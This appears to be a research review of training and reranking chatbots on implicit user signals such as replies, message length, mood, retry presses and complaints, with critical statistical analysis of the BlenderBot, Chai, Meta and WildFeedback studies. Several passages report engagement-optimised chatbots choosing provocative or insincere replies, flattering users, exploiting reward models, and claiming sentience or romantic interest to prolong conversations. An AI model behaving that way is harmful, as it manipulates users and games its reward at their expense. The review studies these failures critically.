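Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on 527 user messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. Visitors had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers treated every message as if its author had marked it safe, as a gaslight troll would. Considering the user's other messages again helped to find poor messages.

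Pang and colleagues cite this work when they explain that users' ratings may be unreliable. But the same people write the next messages, and a rule that looks at one message at a time can't be used to distinguish helpers from trolls. Meta's release includes a version without the conversations where a user triggered the safety classifier. Pang and colleagues don't mention using that version or filtering out hostile users in any other way.

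### Six rules for labelling a reply

Each rule gives a chatbot's reply the proxy label "good" if the user's reaction meets a condition, and "bad" otherwise. The simplest rule, "replied", requires only that the user wrote back, on the theory that people leave after a poor reply. Two others set a minimum length for the user's next message, 20 words in one and 5 in the other, because a user who doesn't want to put time into the conversation may write less.

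The other three rules depend on the mood of the user's next message, which must also have at least 5 words. Two of them use a sentiment model trained on tweets, which classifies the message as positive, neutral or negative. One accepts positive and neutral messages, and the other accepts only positive ones. The third rule uses Hugging Face's *Emotion English DistilRoBERTa-base*, which classifies the message as anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutral, sadness or surprise. This rule accepts only messages classified as joy.

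Suppose a user tells the chatbot about the tomatoes on their balcony, and it answers, "Tomatoes love music. Have you tried singing to yours?" Here are three possible reactions:

- The user closes the window.
- The user writes a 25-word tirade: "That is the worst advice I have ever heard, you useless machine, and I am sick of you pretending to know things you clearly don't."
- The user writes a pleased answer of 9 words: "Ha, I love that, I'll sing to them tonight!"

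| Rule for "good" | Silence | 25-word tirade | Pleased 9-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user replied | Bad | Good | Good |
| At least 20 words | Bad | Good | Bad |
| At least 5 words | Bad | Good | Good |
| Positive or neutral, at least 5 words | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Positive, at least 5 words | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Joy, at least 5 words | Bad | Bad | Good |

The chatbot's reply is the same in all three columns. Every rule that ignores mood labels it good when the user responds with the tirade, and the 20-word rule labels it bad when the user responds with the pleased answer. Pang and colleagues call all these signals coarse.

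The 20-word rule also almost certainly marks most replies as bad, since users' messages averaged about 10 words, although crowdworkers judged most of the replies good. The labels can still be useful for ranking replies if good replies get long answers more often than poor ones do.

The mood rules handle this example well, assuming the two classifiers read the messages correctly. Neither classifier was built for conversations with a chatbot, and Pang and colleagues don't report how accurate they were on BlenderBot's logs. A neutral answer such as "I planted mine in March next to the basil" counts as good under the first mood rule and bad under the other two. All three rules will probably label a kind question bad if it leads the user to share bad news, which is why See and Manning had rejected sentiment.

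### Why short messages count as bad

Pang and colleagues set a five-word minimum in the mood rules because the classifiers struggled with very short messages, as Amazon's text-only model did with a plain "no". They also reasoned that a user who writes only a few words probably doesn't want to engage.

But the minimum length gives a bad label to any reply followed by a short message, so "Love it!" counts against a reply as much as "Shut up" does. Leaving these cases out would have treated them as unknown, but it would also have reduced the training data. The labels therefore mix whether the user was pleased with whether the user wrote a full sentence, and a scorer trained on them learns to predict the combination.

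### How well the scorers predicted the labels

Each scorer is a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters that is often used to classify text. Pang and colleagues tested the scorers on data with as many good labels as bad ones, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Label | Accuracy on balanced data | Used to choose replies? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 words | 76.1% | Yes |
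| The user replied | 67.8% | Yes |
| Joy, at least 5 words | 67.5% | Yes |
| Positive, at least 5 words | 67.0% | Yes |
| At least 5 words | 62.4% | Yes |
| Positive or neutral, at least 5 words | 60.3% | Yes |
| Words in all the user's later messages | 59.5% | No |
| Number of the user's later messages | 58.7% | No |
| Anger or disgust in the next message | About 55% | No |

The researchers dropped the last three signals because the scorers could not predict them well enough. They tried thresholds of 2, 3, 5 and 10 for the number of later messages and 30, 50 and 100 for the total words, and the table shows the best results. Restricting the data to longer conversations didn't get either signal above 60%. The number of later messages is a reasonable idea in theory, but it depends on everything that happens after the reply, including the chatbot's later mistakes.

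Even an accuracy of 67.8% is low when one label is rare. In the conversations that Xu and colleagues counted, the chatbot sent 2.76 million messages and users sent 2.46 million, so about 11% of the chatbot's messages probably went unanswered. Suppose the "replied" scorer is right 67.8% of the time for both answered and unanswered messages. Out of 1,000 chatbot messages, it would correctly flag about 75 of the 110 that went unanswered and wrongly flag about 287 of the 890 that were answered. Only about one in five flagged messages would have ended a conversation.

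### An easy label can still be a bad one

The accuracies measure how well a scorer predicts the label a rule gives a reply, not whether the rule is right. For example, a rule could label a reply good if the user's next message is in capital letters. That label would be worthless, but a scorer could predict it very accurately from the history, because people who type in capitals usually keep doing so.

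Users' habits may also explain why the 20-word label was the easiest to predict. Some people write long messages throughout a conversation, and the scorer's input includes their earlier ones. This improves its accuracy but, as with See and Manning's scorer, doesn't help it choose between 20 replies to the same history. Pang and colleagues report no test of a scorer given only the history, so we can't tell how much of the 76.1% accuracy comes from the user's habits and how much from the effect of the reply.

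A label that is harder to predict may be more useful. The "positive or neutral" rule only just met the accuracy cutoff, at 60.3%, while the total number of later words was dropped at 59.5%. Yet annotators tended to prefer replies chosen with "positive or neutral" to the chatbot's ordinary ones. They showed no such tendency for replies chosen with "replied", even though that label was predicted more accurately.

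Comparing the scorers with people's judgements would be a more direct test. Xu and colleagues did this for a classifier trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from the same website. On messages where three crowdworkers agreed, it matched their verdict 80.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for a classifier trained on crowdworkers' own annotations. These figures aren't directly comparable with Pang and colleagues' 60% to 76%, because Xu and colleagues measured agreement with people about the message itself. Pang and colleagues don't report the same test for their scorers.

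### Choosing among 20 replies

The experiment used a BlenderBot with about 3 billion parameters. Most public users had talked to a much larger one, so the logs were off-policy data.

Pang and colleagues used sample-and-rerank with 20 candidate replies for each conversation history. The small model wrote the candidates by picking each word at random from the most likely ones, using a variant of this sampling method meant to produce fewer factual errors.

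The next table gives the average scores for the model's ordinary replies and the chosen replies over 200 conversations, with a different scorer for each row.

| Scorer's label | Ordinary reply | Chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| The user replied | 0.957 | 0.999 |
| At least 20 words | 0.332 | 0.708 |
| At least 5 words | 0.587 | 0.740 |
| Positive or neutral, at least 5 words | 0.524 | 0.634 |
| Positive, at least 5 words | 0.506 | 0.742 |
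| Joy, at least 5 words | 0.486 | 0.766 |

Scores rise because the method picks the highest-scoring of 20 candidates, and part of the rise must come from the scorer's mistakes, since a candidate it overrates is more likely to be picked. The "replied" scorer gave almost every ordinary reply a high score, so its choice often depended on tiny differences. Those differences can still select very different replies, and this scorer's choices were the most controversial of all.

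Picking from 20 candidates could help even without a good scorer, for instance by avoiding an unusually bad sample. To check for this, Pang and colleagues also had the chatbot send the candidate it had given the highest probability, without using any information about users.

Pang and colleagues chose this method over reinforcement learning partly because earlier work, on machine translation and on training from pairwise feedback, had found that the two perform about equally well. Their method takes more computation for each message. Producing 100 replies on eight graphics processors took up to half an hour, or 18 seconds per reply. They also warn that, because their scorers are imperfect, reinforcement learning would need some protection against reward gaming, where a model learns to exploit a scorer's errors.

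Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on crowdworkers' annotations, users' clicks and safety data, and used it to label the chatbot's past replies as good or bad. They then trained the full-size model to imitate the good replies and avoid the bad ones. After three rounds, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%. They needed crowdworkers to annotate about 23,000 messages, the kind of expense that Pang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

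Pang and colleagues did not deploy the reranked chatbots to the public, so the score of 0.708 is a prediction that users would often write at least 20 words after the chosen replies. Nobody has measured how often they do.

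## Which BlenderBot signals agreed with human judges, and which brought unwanted behaviour

Pang and colleagues tested their scorers by asking people to compare the small BlenderBot's ordinary reply with one that a scorer had picked from 20 candidates for the same conversation. People preferred the replies picked to draw a joyful message from the user, or one of at least 20 words. Replies picked only because the user was likely to write back did no better than the ordinary ones, and more of them were controversial.

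### Which replies people preferred

Five crowdworkers read each conversation and said which reply was much better, or called it a tie. The majority vote decided the result, and comparisons without a majority counted as ties. A tenth of the questions had an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded the ratings of workers who got too many of these wrong.

The win rate is the share of comparisons that the new replies won minus the share they lost. The mood rules in the table also required at least 5 words from the user.

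| How the reply was chosen | Comparisons | Won | Lost | Tied | Win rate | Reported significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 words | 200 | 43.0% | 31.0% | 26.0% | +12.0 | p < 0.05 |
| Joy | 200 | 36.5% | 27.0% | 36.5% | +9.5 | p < 0.05 |
| Positive or neutral | 200 | 37.5% | 29.0% | 33.5% | +8.5 | p between 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Positive | 200 | 38.0% | 31.5% | 30.5% | +6.5 | Not significant |
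| At least 5 words | 100 | 36.0% | 31.0% | 33.0% | +5.0 | Not significant |
| Most probable candidate, no scorer | 100 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 43.0% | +3.0 | Not significant |
| The user replied | 100 | 32.0% | 33.0% | 35.0% | −1.0 | Not significant |

Choosing the most probable candidate, which requires no information about users, gained 3 points over the ordinary replies. This suggests that a small part of the other gains may come from having 20 replies to choose from. Pang and colleagues also compared their two best scorers with this method. The 20-word scorer won 37.0% of comparisons and lost 29.5%, and the joy scorer won 33.0% and lost 29.0%. These leads of 7.5 and 4 points are smaller than the scorers' leads over the ordinary replies, and the paper reports no significance test for these two comparisons.

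### How the replies changed

The researchers then had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, check whether each reply was controversial, off topic, unfriendly, insincere or asking the user for information ("tell me about the dune"). Unfriendly replies could also be confrontational, and insincere ones were deceitful, not genuine or not serious about the conversation.

| How the reply was chosen | Controversial | Unfriendly | Insincere | Off topic | Asks for information | Off topic and asks for information | Average words |
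|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 17.0% | 9.0% | 20.0% | 11.5% | 32.5% | 3.0% | 19.7 |
| Most probable candidate | 16.0% | 7.0% | 16.0% | 13.5% | 43.0% | 4.0% | 18.1 |
| The user replied | 24.5% | 12.5% | 21.0% | 16.0% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 20.2 |
| At least 20 words | 17.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 46.0% | 4.5% | 21.9 |
| At least 5 words | 19.0% | 9.5% | 19.0% | 13.0% | 56.0% | 8.0% | 24.2 |
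| Positive or neutral | 13.0% | 6.0% | 21.0% | 14.5% | 60.0% | 8.0% | 21.9 |
| Positive | 9.5% | 6.0% | 20.0% | 11.0% | 41.0% | 3.5% | 19.4 |
| Joy | 8.5% | 6.0% | 22.5% | 12.0% | 49.0% | 8.0% | 19.4 |

The "replied" scorer raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, possibly because, as Pang and colleagues suggest, provoking users gets them to write back. The joy scorer lowered the share from 17% to 8.5%.

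The paper's abstract says that optimising for conversation length can make replies more controversial or unfriendly. Of the rules based on length, only "replied" raised the shares of both controversial and unfriendly replies by more than two percentage points. The 20-word rule left controversial replies at 17% and raised unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. The 5-word rule raised controversial replies by two points and unfriendly ones by half a point.

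Rewarding long messages from users made the chatbot's replies only modestly longer. Replies chosen by the 20-word scorer averaged 21.9 words, 2.2 more than the ordinary ones. The 5-word scorer's replies were the longest, at 24.2 words, but their win rate was only 5 points, so people were not simply rewarding length. The increase may have been modest partly because the replies were chosen by sample-and-rerank, since one of the MIT chatbots became far more long-winded under reinforcement learning.

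All six scorers made the chatbot ask for information more often. The "positive or neutral" scorer nearly doubled the share of replies that did so, from 32.5% to 60%. Asking a question is an easy way to get an answer of five words or more. Part of the increase did not come from user signals, because choosing the most probable candidate also raised the share, to 43%. This may be because general questions fit almost any conversation.

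The 5-word, "positive or neutral" and joy scorers each raised the share of off-topic requests for information from 3% to 8%. Pang and colleagues point this out for the first two and suspect that slightly irrelevant questions keep the user talking. The joy scorer also had the highest share of insincere replies, though its 22.5% was only slightly above the 20% for ordinary replies. Questions can be insincere too. In one example that the researchers gave the language model, a user says they might go to New York next, and the chatbot asks, "What's New York?", presumably to keep the conversation going.

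### How much 200 replies can show

Pang and colleagues print no margins of error for these behaviours, but the percentages are enough for a rough calculation. The standard error of a share $p$ among $n$ replies is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for the ordinary replies' 17% is $\sqrt{0.17 \times 0.83 / 200} = 0.027$, or 2.7 points. For the difference between two independent shares, the squared errors add up. All the standard errors below are rough calculations of this kind and do not come from the paper.

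| How the reply was chosen | Controversial replies out of 200 | Share and standard error | Change from ordinary replies and standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 34 | 17.0% ± 2.7 | – |
| The user replied | 49 | 24.5% ± 3.0 | +7.5 ± 4.0 |
| At least 5 words | 38 | 19.0% ± 2.8 | +2.0 ± 3.8 |
| At least 20 words | 34 | 17.0% ± 2.7 | 0.0 ± 3.8 |
| Positive or neutral | 26 | 13.0% ± 2.4 | −4.0 ± 3.6 |
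| Positive | 19 | 9.5% ± 2.1 | −7.5 ± 3.4 |
| Joy | 17 | 8.5% ± 2.0 | −8.5 ± 3.3 |

A difference of about two standard errors is the usual minimum for ruling out chance. The differences for the joy and "positive" scorers meet that minimum. The difference for the "replied" scorer falls just short, so the headline finding that it makes a chatbot more controversial is likely but not certain. The 16-point difference between "replied" and joy is much firmer, with a standard error of 3.6. The two scorers choose from the same kind of candidates and differ only in their training labels, so this is the paper's best evidence that the choice of label matters.

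The extra unfriendliness under the 20-word rule is weaker evidence. It amounts to 7 more replies out of 200, a rise of 3.5 points with a standard error of 3.1, and could easily be chance. The growth in questions is not in doubt. For the "positive or neutral" scorer it is 27.5 points, with a standard error of 4.8. (These calculations treat the sets of replies as independent. If they all answer the same 200 conversations, as they probably do, comparing them conversation by conversation could give smaller errors, but that needs the individual results.)

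The language model's labels also contain errors. Pang and colleagues compared the labels with their own judgements on 50 random examples and found more than 90% agreement for each property. This is a weak check for rare behaviours. If 9% of replies are unfriendly, a model that labels every reply friendly matches the researchers' judgements 91% of the time but misses every unfriendly reply.

### Second batches only for the promising signals

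The win rates are less certain than the controversy figures. If a set of replies wins a share $w$ of $n$ comparisons and loses a share $l$, the standard error of its win rate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{w+l-(w-l)^2}{n}}.$$

The standard error is 6 points for the 20-word rule's gain of 12, and 8 points for the "replied" rule's loss of 1. The "replied" rule's true effect could therefore be a gain or a loss of 10 points. The 13-point gap between the two rules has a standard error of about 10, so the experiment can't show that crowdworkers would prefer one to the other.

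The reported significance may also be slightly overstated. A standard two-sided test on the published percentages gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the 20-word rule, 0.09 for joy and 0.14 for "positive or neutral". The paper's lower values for the two mood rules would fit a one-sided test, which checks only whether the new replies are better. Pang and colleagues describe all three rules as significantly better than the ordinary chatbot and mention no adjustment for testing six rules.

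The researchers collected 100 comparisons for each rule, then another 100 only if the first batch showed a large enough lead. This can exaggerate the differences between rules. Suppose two rules have no real effect, but by luck one scores +8 in its first 100 comparisons and the other scores −8. Only the first rule gets a second batch. If that batch comes out at 0, the first rule finishes on +4 while the other stays at −8, leaving a gap of 12 points between two useless rules. Results from the second batches alone would avoid this problem, since luck in the first batch could not affect them, but the paper gives only the combined figures.

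### What the judges had to value

Pang and colleagues told the crowdworkers that a good reply is "sensible, engaging, and friendly". These standards are reasonable for small talk, but asking for friendliness favours a scorer that avoids unfriendly replies, and asking for engagement favours one trained on users' willingness to write at length. Nobody asked the crowdworkers whether the replies were true or useful. The crowdworkers also read the conversations as outsiders, so the results don't show whether the users themselves would have liked the new replies better.

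The crowdworkers applied the standard consistently. On 200 comparisons that the researchers also judged, without knowing which method produced which reply, the crowdworkers gave the same answer 86% of the time and the opposite answer 6.5% of the time. In the remaining cases, one side called a tie.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the researchers' first choice as a judge because it was much cheaper. It agreed with them on only 64.5% of the comparisons and gave the opposite answer on 14%. Based on the published breakdown of answers, its agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was about 0.46, compared with 0.79 for the crowdworkers. It also called ties less often than the researchers did, in 17% of cases compared with 31.5%.

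The model's judgments matched the crowdworkers' more closely when averaged over many comparisons. Both groups of judgments put "replied" last. But the model ranked the "positive or neutral" scorer first, with a win rate of 19 points, followed by joy with 15 and the 20-word rule with 12.

The model's instructions may explain part of the difference. They included eight worked examples, three of which explain that the winning reply was better because it invited more conversation or asked for advice. In one, the user likes greasy pizza, and a reply that moves on to other hobbies beats one that shares the user's enthusiasm for pizza. The "positive or neutral" scorer picked more replies that asked for information than any other scorer did, so a model given these examples would probably favour it.

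### Leaving out the bad replies

Pang and colleagues also recalculated the win rates after excluding new replies that were off topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere. The 20-word scorer then won 47.5% of comparisons and lost 31.6%, which raised its net win rate from 12 to 15.9 points. The joy scorer won 41.3% and lost 24.5%, which raised its net win rate from 9.5 to 16.8 points. They conclude that developers could gain more from these signals by adding safeguards against bad replies.

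The conclusion is sensible, but the calculation doesn't support it very well. As described, it removed only the proposed method's bad replies and kept all of the ordinary chatbot's replies. Almost any method would look better in such a comparison. A fairer test would apply the same filter to both chatbots and let each choose another reply when the filter rejected the first.

Pang and colleagues also worry that filtering out controversial messages could reduce discussion of serious matters, such as anger about social injustice or everyday misfortune, though they did not test this. Suppose a user writes that their landlord is evicting them. Few honest replies would lead to a joyful next message, so a scorer that rewards joy would probably favour a reply that cheers the user up or changes the subject. The language model was asked only whether a reply contained anything controversial, which doesn't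 separate provocation from a frank answer to a difficult question. Part of the drop from 17% to 8.5% could therefore come from losing frank answers.

### Chai's test with live users

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had tried a similar method with live chatbot users. Their company, Chai Research, runs an app where users talk to characters such as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

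One label marks a reply as good if the user sent at least $K$ more messages. With $K=1$, this is the same idea as the "replied" rule. With $K=2$, the last two replies before the user leaves both count as bad. Another label marks a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to ask for a different one. A combined label counts a reply as good only if the user continued and did not press the button.

For each label, the team trained a scorer, usually a version of the small language model GPT-2, and used it to pick the best of 4 candidate replies. They randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a scorer. In the longest experiment, they followed at least 10,000 new users per group for 30 days. The table shows the percentage change compared with the chatbot without a scorer.

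| Label used to train the scorer | Average conversation length | Requests for another reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continued | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| User did not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

The changes are relative, so if 10 of 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the combined label would have raised that to about 13.

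The label that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The label based on the retry button had about twice that effect, though it hardly changed the length of conversations. Conversation length is therefore a doubtful proxy even for Chai's goal of keeping people on the app. Users who ask for another reply may be more likely to be annoyed with the one they got than users who stop writing, who may have run out of time.

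Using a larger scorer and more data, 12 million training examples, lengthened conversations further, raising the average length by 50.9% with the continuation label and 20.6% with the retry label. Irvine and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because a scorer that predicts whether users will continue is trained for almost what conversation length measures.

The app also collects explicit feedback by asking users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars. Scorers trained on the ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2% to 9.8%, much less than the continuation label did. Success was measured by conversation length, which again favours the continuation label, and ratings that are nearly all at the maximum leave a scorer little to learn from. The best cut-offs were two or three stars, so the ratings were more useful for avoiding poor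 replies than for finding excellent ones.

### Long conversations and slow servers

Conversation length is awkward to measure. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on Chai lasted ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% ran to more than 500 and 0.1% to more than 5,000. Because such long conversations can greatly shift an average, the team averaged only those of up to 100 messages. A scorer that pushed some conversations past 100 would then look worse, because those conversations would drop out of the average. Free users could also send at most 70 messages a day, and many reached the limit in a single conversation. Under the continuation label, the last reply before the limit would look like one that had driven the user away.

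The team also deliberately delayed the chatbot's replies. One extra second shortened conversations by 3.0%, and two seconds by 6.1%. When users leave because the server is slow, the last reply is wrongly labelled as bad. This need not bias a scorer much if delays are random, but it adds noise. In sample-and-rerank, writing more candidates takes longer and costs more, so the team stayed with 4 as a compromise, even though choosing from 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%.

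Irvine and colleagues report no judgements of the replies from people outside the conversation. They did not count controversial, unfriendly or manipulative replies, or ask users whether the conversations had been good for them. Their paper also seems unfinished. It gives the benefit of $K=2$ as "X%", and its abstract claims gains in conversation length of up to 70%, although the largest in its tables is 50.9%. The live comparisons are still good evidence that a scorer of this kind changes what users do, because they used large random groups.

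The BlenderBot experiment has the opposite gap, since judges read the replies but no user answered them. The two results are compatible. Provocative replies could lengthen conversations on Chai while leaving crowdworkers unimpressed, and Chai's figures would show only the longer conversations. Such replies might also affect Chai's users differently, because someone who opens an app to argue with a fictional villain may enjoy a confrontational reply. Pang and colleagues cite the Chai work and present their own as showing that engagement metrics have negative consequences, which other signals can reduce. CHAI's *Applied Research* page describes engagement and monetisation as the metrics that rise when its AI improves.

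### Predicted continuation in Meta's character chatbots

Meta later tried using whether people kept chatting as a signal in its own products. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the chatbot behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained one model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within 10 minutes of a reply, and others to predict reactions such as a thumbs-up. The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' comparisons of replies.

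In a small Meta study, predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up correlated highly with the preference model and gave similar results when used to compare versions of the chatbot. This seems more encouraging than the "replied" result for BlenderBot, but the tests differ. Meta compared whole versions, averaging over many conversations, while the BlenderBot judges compared two replies to the same message. Meta's annotators also ranked replies by how engaging they were, so the agreement shows that two measures of engagement match but gives little evidence of whether the replies were accurate or good for the user.

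Nie and colleagues decided against using the predicted reactions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could exploit their biases. Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs favours long answers over questions. They also tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so training on thumbs also rewards flattery. The share of positive reactions varies with the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image requests, so a scorer can predict reactions well from the type alone, without judging the reply. Scorers also relied too heavily on the mood of earlier messages, a problem that See and Manning had already found in Chirpy Cardinal.

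The team used predicted continuation and thumbs-up only as extra scores when selecting replies to train on, and reports that this was enough to prevent over-optimisation.

Nie and colleagues' twelfth version shows what can happen when a chatbot is optimised too strongly for a reward. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. In a live test, one of Meta's two measures of engagement was flat (+0.05%) and the other fell by 2.9%. The chatbot's use of emojis had also jumped. The scores from predicted continuation and thumbs-up had been rising up to this version, so the problem apparently did not show up in them either. The team now treats any reward-model win rate above 65% as a danger sign. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, but Nie and colleagues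 do not report whether users were better off.

### What keeps a conversation going

Some of the things that keep people talking are harmful. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They used a language model to label the messages, then estimated how a message's content related to the length of the rest of the conversation, adjusting for the message's position. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, it was more than 50% longer.

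These people are not typical users, and the labels agreed only moderately with human judgement (a kappa of 0.57). Causation could also run the other way, since someone already attached to a chatbot will probably talk to it for longer. Still, a rule that marks only the last reply or two of a conversation as bad would label almost all of the chatbot's declarations of love in such a log as good.

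## Complaints and rephrasings in logs of general-purpose assistants

People mostly use assistants such as ChatGPT to get something done, like writing a script or shortening a cover letter, so they have a practical reason to ask for a fix when a reply falls short. Researchers have studied these reactions mainly in two collections of real conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 language models, many of them from a site where visitors test chatbots against each other. WildChat contains a million conversations with ChatGPT and GPT-4, which people could use for free if they agreed to share what they wrote. Several teams have trained models on reactions from these datasets, and they disagree about how much it helped.

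### Five kinds of reaction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' reactions into praise and four negative kinds. They wanted categories that a reader could recognise from the text without guessing at the user's mood, so they left out users who moved on to another question. One of the three researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. Of the 223 left, 77 contained a total of 101 reactions. The examples below are invented and involve the travel chatbot that listed Saturday's trains instead of Sunday's.

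| Reaction | Example | Cases out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Leeds to York, this Sunday, before noon" | 37 |
| Points out the error and corrects it | "Those are Saturday's times, I need Sunday" | 18 |
| Points out the error without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Asks for clarification | "Do any of these run on Sunday?" | 24 |
| Praises the reply | "Perfect, thanks" | 9 |

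The categories allow different kinds of training. A correction can guide a better reply, while "That's wrong" only marks the old reply as bad. A user who rephrases a request is making it again, so the replies to the two versions can form a preference pair if the second reply is better. Requests for clarification are the mildest negative reactions, since the reply was broadly right but left something out.

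A second annotator who reread the first 100 conversations agreed fairly well with the first about where there was feedback (kappa 0.65). When both saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect such reactions to become more common as chatbots improve. As evidence, they cite a sample of 100 conversations with Hancock and colleagues' self-feeding chatbot, in which the chatbot made 48 errors but users reacted negatively only 11 times. That is less than half the rate in LMSYS. But the older chatbot's users were crowdworkers making small talk, who had little reason to get a wrong answer fixed.

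### Extracting the reactions with a language model

To search the rest of the collection, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave each conversation to Mixtral, an open language model, with a description of the five categories. They instructed Mixtral to quote any of the user's words that fit a category and to name the category. A script then discarded any quotation that did not appear in a user's message.

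On the hand-annotated conversations, Mixtral labeled 134 reactions, of which 58 matched the annotator's, for a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.58. It chose the right category in only 38 cases, but it never confused praise with complaints, and some of its errors are debatable. For example, one user asked a chatbot how it worked, got a general answer, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the annotator labeled it a new question.

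Results got worse when the researchers dropped the categories and asked Mixtral only for passages that revealed the user's satisfaction. It returned 693 passages, and none matched. Many were users' original requests, written before the chatbot had replied. Asking Mixtral to rate its confidence didn't help either, because it gave over 96% of its findings the top score.

The full run covered 334,319 conversations long enough to contain a reaction. It produced 173,859 reactions, about 15 negative ones for every positive one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that users have more to gain from correcting a chatbot than from thanking it, since a correction may get them a better answer.

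### Training on praised replies

The researchers then trained three models on 8,448 praised replies. The models had been pretrained to continue text but not to hold a conversation. For each model, a human annotator compared 100 pairs of answers from before and after this training. The trained version won 69% of comparisons for the model with 1.4 billion parameters, 81.5% for the one with 2.8 billion, and 77% for Mistral, which has 7 billion.

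Almost any chat data would improve a model that hasn't been trained on conversations, so they also trained Mistral on the same number of randomly chosen chat replies. They then used KTO, a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad and so doesn't need preference pairs. They marked a reply as bad if the user had pointed out an error in it. The table shows how often each version beat the pretrained Mistral according to three automatic judges, two of them reward models.

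| Mistral trained on | Eurus | FsfairX | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replies | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Praised replies | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Praised replies, then KTO with criticised ones | 74% | 75% | 79% |

Training on random replies produced most of the improvement. Selecting praised replies added 3 to 6 points, and using the criticised ones as well added another 1 to 4. All three judges ranked the versions in the same order, which is some evidence that the reactions helped. But the trained versions were compared only with the pretrained models, not with each other, and the paper reports significance tests only for wins in those comparisons.

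### WildFeedback's preference pairs

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from JUICER's) used dissatisfied messages in WildChat to build preference pairs. GPT-4o read each conversation and checked every user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude or following the chatbot's advice, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual mistake. It classified 8,186 of 628,467 messages as satisfied and 27,711 as dissatisfied.

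Human annotators checked a sample of 50 conversations. GPT-4o agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. Its dissatisfaction labels were correct 83% of the time, but it missed slightly more than half of the messages that expressed dissatisfaction. Requests for a revision made up half of the dissatisfaction the annotators marked, and factual errors another 19%. A revision request such as "make it shorter" can be a complaint or just the next step in the work.

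For each dissatisfied message, GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted, such as concise and direct answers. It then wrote a new reply using this summary as an instruction, along with an instruction to be safe. The new reply became the preferred one, and the reply that had drawn the complaint became the rejected one. This produced 20,281 pairs.

In a second version, the model being trained wrote both replies, the preferred one with the summary and the rejected one without it. The smaller models followed the summaries less reliably, so the researchers kept only the pairs where GPT-4o judged that the preferred reply suited the user better. This left between 9,194 and 11,509 pairs for each model.

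They first trained each model to reproduce the preferred replies, then applied direct preference optimisation, the most common form of preference tuning. For a preferred reply $x^+$ and a rejected reply $x^-$ to the same history $c$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(x^+\mid c)}{\pi_0(x^+\mid c)}-\log\frac{\pi(x^-\mid c)}{\pi_0(x^-\mid c)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the same model before this step, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred reply more likely, relative to where it started, than the rejected one. The constant $\beta$, which was 0.1 here, limits how far the model moves.

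For comparison, Shi and colleagues trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with no user feedback in which GPT-4 picks the best of several replies. The table gives win rates, as judged by GPT-4, on two sets of test questions. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for reply length.

| Model | Author of the training replies | AlpacaEval 2: before | WildFeedback | UltraFeedback | Arena-Hard: before | WildFeedback | UltraFeedback |
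|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | GPT-4o | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 15.4 | 32.4 | 30.5 |
| Phi 3 | Phi 3 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 27.2 | 15.4 | 30.1 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 3 | GPT-4o | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 20.6 | 32.9 | 32.6 |
| LLaMA 3 | LLaMA 3 | 22.9 | 30.1 | 28.8 | 20.6 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen 2 | GPT-4o | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 27.9 | 27.6 |
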